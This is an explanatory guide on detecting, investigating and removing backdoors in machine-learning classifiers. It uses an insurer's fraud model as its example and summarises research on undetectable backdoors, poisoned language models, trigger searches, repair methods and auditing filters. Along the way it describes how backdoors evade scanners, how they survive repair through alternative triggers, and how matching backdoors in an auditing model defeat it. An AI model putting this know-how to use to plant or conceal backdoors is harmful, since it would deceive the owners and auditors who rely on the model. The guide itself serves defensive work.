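- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences very much, so two inputs that are far apart after the first layer remain fairly far apart at the end.
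- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

The provider can then plant a secret pattern z so that, for every input x,

M(x + z) ≈ M(x)

even though x + z is a very different input. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody else can feasibly find such a pair. The probability that a test flags a backdoored model can exceed the probability that it flags an honest one by at most about √(m/n), leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. A tester with unlimited computing power could find patterns like z by trying every possibility, but honest models contain them too, so finding one proves nothing.

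This backdoor makes two different inputs look alike to the model, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the label freely, which the insurer's fraudster would want to do. The bound is informative only when m is much smaller than n. The researchers' demonstration, on small pictures of clothes, reduced 784 pixels (n) to 256 values (m). That makes √(m/n) 0.57, which would not rule out an effective test. The researchers leave the exact figure for particular network sizes to future work.

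### Why real backdoors may still be detectable

The theorems establish that some backdoors can escape detection, but a particular attacker's backdoor may not be one of them. Most of the attacks in earlier sections differ from those the theorems cover. For example, a claims handler who mislabels 25 claims controls neither the random numbers nor the structure of the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* suggests that poisoned data probably leave statistical traces that a tester could find.

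The two weights-visible results do not cover the insurer's classifier either. Its first layer comes from a trained language model, and its last layer reduces many values to a choice between two labels, which breaks the second condition of the 2026 theorem. Even a classifier with ten labels would probably break that condition, so the researchers used a model that produces numerical descriptions of images for their demonstration. The query-only result does apply, but the insurer has the weights, so its tests are not limited to queries.

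These restrictions may not last. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* cites two other papers from 2026 on more practical image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues base an undetectability result for pre-trained classifiers on sparse PCA, and Eggen and colleagues report that their backdoor withstood several defences in experiments. A 2024 result covers some language models, but it is far too inefficient for practical use and requires even honest models to contain deliberately scrambled code.

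The proofs imply that customers cannot use any test to certify that a model from an untrusted provider is free of backdoors. Tests can still detect backdoors planted by attackers who lack the skill, access or patience to build undetectable ones.

### Testing suspected triggers

Scanners for language models suit the insurer's classifier poorly, so the most useful test is probably to have the data team add possible triggers to fraudulent claims and check whether the labels change. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) gives some reason to expect this to work better than an automated search. Its method looks for text that a backdoored language model has learned to ignore. The real trigger ranked first for every suspect model when the researchers included it in a list of 192 candidates, but a search program that had to build the trigger from random text never succeeded.

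The insurer can take its candidates from the training claims:

1. List every phrase that appears in at least ten claims, and every garage name and phrase that appear together in at least ten.
2. Pick 20 fraudulent claims that the classifier labels correctly.
3. Add each candidate to all 20 claims and count how many labels change to "genuine".
4. Repeat the test on 200 other claims for any candidate that changes more than half of the labels.
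5. Ask an investigator whether the surviving candidates are legitimate evidence that a claim is genuine.

With 20,000 candidates, the third step takes 400,000 queries, or a little over an hour at 100 claims a second. The insurer has to include pairs because its attacker might use a trigger that works only when a garage's name appears next to a certain phrase. Testing every combination of 2,000 garages and 20,000 phrases would take about three months at the same speed, so the list contains only pairs that occur in the data.

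This list should include any trigger planted by a dishonest claims handler, because that trigger has to appear in the training claims to have any effect. It may miss triggers planted by the cloud platform, the contractor or the publisher of the base model, who can all train on text the insurer never sees. Auditors and fraud investigators can suggest more triggers to test, such as odd spellings, unusual punctuation and particular claim amounts.

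A candidate can pass all five steps even if nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" backdoors by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. If every past claim from one garage happened to be honest, the classifier might associate that garage's name with honest claims. The insurer should correct this shortcut anyway, because a fraudster could exploit it as easily as a planted trigger.

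### An acceptance procedure

The customer should agree on the pass marks before delivery and run the tests on the system that will serve the model. *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model can behave well on an auditor's platform and maliciously on another, because platforms round numbers slightly differently.

| Access | Tests | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
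| Weights | Accuracy for each label; suspected triggers; a scanner that suits the type of model; the same tests before and after any fine-tuning | None of the tested triggers works, and the model probably has no strong backdoor of a kind that the scanner usually catches |
| Queries only | Accuracy for each label, with fresh examples each time; suspected triggers mixed in with ordinary requests; a query-based scanner if one suits the model | The service answered these inputs properly on the day of the test |
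| Queries only, with the customer's own fine-tuning data | The query-only tests; suspected triggers drawn from the data; a comparison with a second fine-tuned model | The customer's data probably didn't plant a backdoor with one of the tested triggers |

A customer who has the weights should first test the scanner on models known to be clean or backdoored. If it flags none of 30 clean models, its false-positive rate is probably below 10 per cent. The customer should also plant harmless backdoors in a few models and check that the scanner finds them. The clean models must not be built from the suspected base model, because they could inherit a backdoor from it. Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning could also miss a backdoor in the base model, since both versions would contain it.

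If the customer can only query the model, the choice of scanner depends on the service. BAIT needs a language model that returns the probabilities of its outputs. For image classifiers, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes DeBackdoor, which needs only queries and a set of clean samples smaller than 1 per cent of the training data. It searches many possible triggers, including shapes, patches and blended patterns. According to the same survey, searches of this general kind have trouble with triggers made of several parts. The customer should repeat the tests whenever the provider announces a new version, and occasionally at other times.

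Customers of managed fine-tuning chose the training examples, so they can also pay for a second fine-tuning job that leaves out one department's examples, then test the same suspected triggers on both models. If a phrase changes the first model's labels but not the second's, that department's data are the likely cause. If it changes both models' labels, the cause may be the base model, the provider or the remaining data. Each department the customer wants to check requires another job.

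### How much a pass is worth

Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the test, d the share of backdoored models that the test catches, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. After a pass, the probability of a backdoor is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that one in a hundred models from a little-known supplier has a backdoor, and that the test catches 88 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If a model passes, the probability that it has a backdoor falls from 1 per cent to 0.13 per cent. If the test flags it, the probability rises to only about 15 per cent, so the insurer should investigate before accusing anyone.

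These figures hold only if the attacker's backdoor resembles the ones on which the researchers measured the 88 per cent detection rate. A provider can run any published scanner before delivery and keep adjusting the backdoor until the model passes. If this cuts the detection rate to 10 per cent, a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence against backdoors from poisoned data or careless suppliers than against one planted by a skilled training provider. The insurer can make it harder for providers to test against its scanner by not telling them which scanner it uses or which triggers it tries.

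## What to do with a suspect model

A failed test rarely proves that a model has a backdoor, so the insurer should start with steps that it can reverse.

### The first day

1. Stop the model. If it isn't in service yet, the insurer blocks that version in the registry. If it is, the digital department stops paying claims automatically and sends those labelled "genuine" to investigators. Going back to version 6 helps only if version 6 doesn't share the suspect component.
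2. Copy the evidence. This includes the checkpoints, dataset versions, container image, provenance records and access logs, as well as the live claims and the model's decisions on them. The copies go into storage that nobody under suspicion can reach.
3. Revoke access. The insurer cancels the passwords, keys and roles of every person and job that could have changed the suspect component, all at the same moment so that nobody gets a warning.
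4. Find the last component that it can still trust.
5. Decide whether to rebuild the model, repair it or keep using it behind a filter.

Copying comes before revoking because closing an account can delete its logs. If somebody may be destroying evidence, the insurer should reverse the order.

A customer of a managed fine-tuning service has no checkpoints to copy. The provider could change the model at any time, so the customer should save the suspicious inputs together with the model's answers. It should also ask the provider in writing to keep the records of the job.

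### Finding the last trustworthy component

Provenance records list what went into a model, but they don't identify which component caused the problem. If the tests have produced a working trigger, the data team can try it on the saved checkpoints. A backdoor that appears suddenly between two checkpoints suggests that somebody edited the weights or switched the data during the run. One that grows steadily from the start is more likely to come from the data, labels or code, although the attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' paper also added changes gradually. The checkpoints are weak evidence if the platform is suspect, since it supplied them.

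A better test is to replace one component at a time. The data team first repeats the training on the insurer's own machine with the same claims, code and base model. If the trigger still works, one of those three is the likely cause, and the team can then swap the base model, replace the contractor's code, or leave out one department's claims. If the trigger doesn't work after the first repeat, the team should suspect the platform. It should also repeat that run once or twice, because a weak backdoor might fail to form by chance.

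These runs are affordable for the insurer, since one pass over its claims should take less than half an hour.

### Rebuild, repair or filter

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | The owner has data, code and a base model that it trusts | It has trusted the wrong component |
| Repair | The owner has the weights and some trusted examples, but can't repeat the training | The backdoor survives in another form |
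| Keep serving behind a filter | The owner can only query the model, or can't replace it quickly | The filter misses the trigger |

The insurer should nearly always rebuild a suspect model, because the training job is short. Repair suits a company that bought a model trained on millions of examples the company has never seen.

### How repair works

According to *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), repairing a model usually requires full access to it and a set of clean examples of the same kind as the training data, about 1 per cent the size of the training set. The insurer would need 500 claims, and somebody outside the suspect department would have to label them.

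The simplest method is to train the model further on those trusted examples. This removes the backdoor only if the training disturbs the weights the backdoor depends on, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always do.

To prune a model, the owner runs the trusted examples through it and deletes the units that are least active. This assumes that the backdoor uses its own units, which stay inactive until the trigger appears. According to Li and colleagues, a well-known version called fine-pruning greatly reduces accuracy when the owner has few clean examples, and fails against backdoors designed to evade it.

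Their own method first trains the model to get a few clean examples wrong, which suppresses its ordinary skill and makes the backdoor easier to see. The owner then restores the skill and prunes the units responsible for the backdoor. They tested the method on ten image attacks and six text attacks, using texts including film reviews and news articles. The text experiments make the method more relevant to the insurer than those tested only on images.

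The third method, unlearning, requires a known trigger. The owner adds the trigger to trusted examples, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them. At the insurer, the data team would add the garage's name and the phrase to fraudulent claims and label them "fraudulent". This targets the backdoor directly, but it relies on the recovered trigger being the only input that activates the backdoor.

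### Other triggers may still work

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested that assumption on image classifiers. Before it chooses a label, a network turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The researchers averaged the features of clean images, did the same for those images with the trigger added, and calculated the direction from one average to the other:

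d = (average with trigger − average without) ÷ length of that difference

They then moved the features of 100 clean images along d without adding the trigger. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from 7 per cent to about 90 per cent at six tenths of the usual distance, and almost 100 per cent at the full distance. The model was therefore responding to a direction in its features, and the original trigger was only one way to push an image in that direction.

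They searched for alternative triggers, which are small changes to each image that produce the attacker's label and also move the features along d. They tested these triggers on models that had been through one of two repair methods, BAN or NAD. BAN disturbs the network's units during further training to suppress those that favour the attacker's label. NAD trains the suspect model to imitate the internal activity of a clean one. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, where guessing among ten labels would score 10 per cent.

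| Original trigger | After BAN: original, per cent | After BAN: alternative, per cent | After NAD: original, per cent | After NAD: alternative, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Faint picture over the whole image (Blend) | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Different pattern for each image (Input-Aware) | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

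An owner who tested only the original trigger would have concluded that nearly all these repairs had worked. Similarly, unlearning the original trigger usually reduced its success to about chance, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

The researchers also tried to unlearn the alternative triggers. In one CIFAR-10 model, the triggers for the first three attacks still worked 96 to 99 per cent of the time after the model had trained on them with the correct labels. The success rate of the Input-Aware triggers dropped to 18 per cent, but a new search that allowed larger changes succeeded 74 per cent of the time.

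The paper's introduction gives alternative triggers a success rate above 90 per cent after repair, but the results for BAN and NAD range from 63 to 87 per cent. A more serious weakness is that the researchers don't report running the same search on a clean model. Attackers can fool most image classifiers with small, carefully computed changes to the image, so part of that success may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

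Abad and colleagues also computed each alternative trigger for a single image, with access to the model. A dishonest claimant wouldn't have that access, but a dishonest training provider could have kept a copy of the original model. Some alternative triggers computed before unlearning still worked afterwards, so the insurer can't declare a repaired model safe just because the known trigger has stopped working.

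The NAD experiment involved a clean model trained on the full untampered dataset. A company that had such a model could deploy it and discard the suspect one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since some backdoors are provably undetectable, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an owner could remove one without detecting it first. In its example, which is close to the insurer's, a tax authority buys a fraud classifier and accepts, without further review, the tax returns it passes.

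The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose that a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers, within a fixed range that wraps round like a clock, but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs scattered at random. Somebody who wants x + y can pick a random number u and use P three times, to work out

(x + u) + (y − u)

The u cancels out, so the answer should still be x + y. Each of the three uses has about a 15 per cent chance of error, so the result is right at least 55 per cent of the time. Repeating this with many values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

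A similar procedure can protect a model. To answer one suspicious input, it queries the model on several random inputs that look ordinary and combines the answers. An attacker can corrupt the answer to a chosen input, but corrupting a large share of ordinary inputs would ruin the model's accuracy. Combining the answers works only if the right answers to different inputs are mathematically related, so the method covers only certain tasks:

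- For yes-or-no questions whose right answers come close to a rule with a few dominant components, it can produce an entire clean model. Examples are shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few facts.
- For numerical predictions that come close to a linear or polynomial formula, it can clean one answer at a time, which takes less computing.

The cleaned model is guaranteed to be essentially the same as one from a source the attacker never influenced. It will be accurate on average, though it may still get a particular case wrong. The method needs only queries and does not depend on the supplier's honesty.

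Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models in future. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and none of the later repair and filtering studies described here uses the method. The insurer shouldn't rely on it. There is no obvious reason why fraud in written accident reports should follow a simple formula, and if a shallow decision tree could recognise it, the data team could train one itself.

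### Filters and auditing models for customers without the weights

A customer who can only query a model can't repair it, but can change what goes in or check what comes out. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, describe a filter that cleans every image before the customer sends it to the provider. It works in three stages:

1. One network finds patches that don't fit their surroundings, and another paints over them.
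2. A third network estimates any faint pattern spread across the image and subtracts it.
3. The filter adds a little random noise to break up triggers that people can't see, then removes the noise in 20 small steps.

The customer trains the first three networks on its own clean images, to which it adds artificial triggers.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, leave the image alone and check the answer. Their system, PRISM, shows the same image to a separate general-purpose model, usually CLIP, which gives every possible label a score. PRISM then calculates

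Δ = exp(score of the suspect model's label − highest score of any other label)

A small Δ means that the auditing model disagrees with the suspect model. PRISM keeps running statistics of Δ for each label, and when a value falls about two standard deviations below that label's average, PRISM replaces the suspect model's answer with the auditing model's.

Each study used eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives ranges for BDFirewall and averages for PRISM.

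| Measure | BDFirewall | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without the defence, per cent | 90.1–93.8 | 92.0 |
| Clean accuracy with it, per cent | 84.6–91.9 | 93.2 |
| Attack success rate without it, per cent | 89.7–100 | 96.4 |
| Attack success rate with it, per cent | 0.9–4.4 | 0.8 |
| Time for one image, seconds | 0.12 | 0.0125 |

The times come from separate studies, so they are only a rough guide. BDFirewall takes about 30 times as long as classifying the image without it. It also reduces accuracy more on harder tasks, by 5 to 11 percentage points on CIFAR-100. Stopping an attack doesn't always restore the right answer. On CIFAR-10, the model correctly labelled 75 to 91 per cent of triggered images after filtering.

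BDFirewall failed when the trigger was a natural part of the picture. In that test, the backdoored model gave the attacker's label to any green car, and the filter did not change the color because green is normal for a car. A garage's name in an accident report would be similarly hard to filter out, because deleting it would also remove a fact the insurer needs.

PRISM can work even when the auditor is much less accurate than the suspect model. CLIP alone recognised only 25 per cent of the traffic signs in one collection, compared with 98 per cent for the suspect model. With PRISM, accuracy on ordinary signs fell by 1 to 6 percentage points in tests of three attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded more than 6.7 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues still warn that auditing is weaker in specialised fields that general models cover poorly. An attacker who knows about the auditor can also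 try to mislead it. When Xu and colleagues wrote the name of the attacker's label on the pictures, the attack success rate rose from 1.3 to 15.6 per cent.

They then planted a backdoor in the auditing model itself.

| Backdoor in the auditing model | Clean accuracy, per cent | Attack success rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 0.2 |
| Different trigger | 93.6 | 0.8 |
| Same trigger, different label | 93.9 | 0.0 |
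| Same trigger, same label | 93.7 | 100 |

When the two backdoors targeted different labels, the models' predictions differed and PRISM detected the attack. When the backdoors shared both a trigger and a target label, PRISM gave no protection, and accuracy on clean inputs did not reveal the attack. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to compromise two independent supply chains to plant matching backdoors, but this holds only if the customer keeps the supply chains independent. Two models built from the same download could inherit the same backdoor, so the auditor should have a different publisher and base model from the suspect model.

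Neither study tested a text classifier, but the insurer could apply the same idea. It could train a simple second classifier on claims that no suspect had handled, and send investigators any claim that the suspect model passes but the second classifier flags. If the suspect model passes 9,000 claims a year and the second classifier flags a tenth of them, investigators have 900 more to read. Because a person makes the final decision, the second classifier doesn't have to be very accurate.

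### When the cloud platform is suspect

Suppose the cloud platform reports a break-in, and a fraud investigator then finds that an odd spelling makes the classifier pass fraudulent claims. The spelling appears in none of the 50,000 training claims, so the claims department's labels can't be the cause. A second handler approved the data, and the data team reviewed the code and wrote the loss calculation itself. The base model's hash matches the one on record.

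Retraining elsewhere is sound here, as long as the insurer takes nothing from the platform. The insurer starts from its own copy of the approved claims and repeats the preparation step, because the platform ran that too. It rebuilds the container image, supplies new random numbers and reuses no checkpoints. It then trains on its own machine, or with a provider that doesn't rent machines from the same platform.

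The data team can also use the new model to check whether the platform was the cause. Suppose the old model passed 190 of 200 fraudulent claims with the odd spelling and 30 of the same claims without it. If the platform was the cause, the new model should pass about 30 either way. If the spelling still makes a large difference, the platform was probably not the cause, and the team should replace the base model and then the code.

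Repairing the old weights would save the insurer only one short training job, and it would still have a model from a platform it no longer trusts. Until the new model passes its tests, investigators should read the claims that the old model would have approved. The insurer should not use version 6 as a substitute if it was trained on the same platform.

### When the labels are suspect

If the trigger is the garage's name next to the phrase the dishonest handler added, retraining on the same claims would recreate the backdoor no matter which machine is used.

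The insurer has to correct the data first. If the handler worked on 5,000 of the 50,000 claims, including the 600 corrections in the edit log, one person would need about four weeks to read them all at two minutes each. The data team can restore the service sooner by retraining from the base model on the other 45,000. This will probably reduce accuracy only slightly, unless the handler specialised in one kind of claim. The team must also remove the handler's claims from the test set, because any false labels there would count as right answers.

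Other handlers can then review the 5,000 claims and return them to the training set. They need the telephone recordings because the handler changed the accounts as well as the labels. If they correct a label but miss the added phrase, little harm is done, because the model then learns from that claim that the phrase can appear in a fraudulent one.

The insurer should keep the altered versions as evidence. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't keep the trigger's rule secret from a well-equipped owner. The model learned the rule from labelled examples, so an owner with as many examples, marked to show which contain the trigger, can run the same training to get a detector for it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct every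 backdoor that worked for the attacker. The proof doesn't cover a training provider who edits the weights or chooses the random numbers.

The detector doesn't remove the backdoor, and investigators need enough marked examples to build it. They can use the edit log to find such examples among the 25 claims that the handler altered. They can then run the detector on every claim the insurer has paid since the model went into service, and reopen those it flags.
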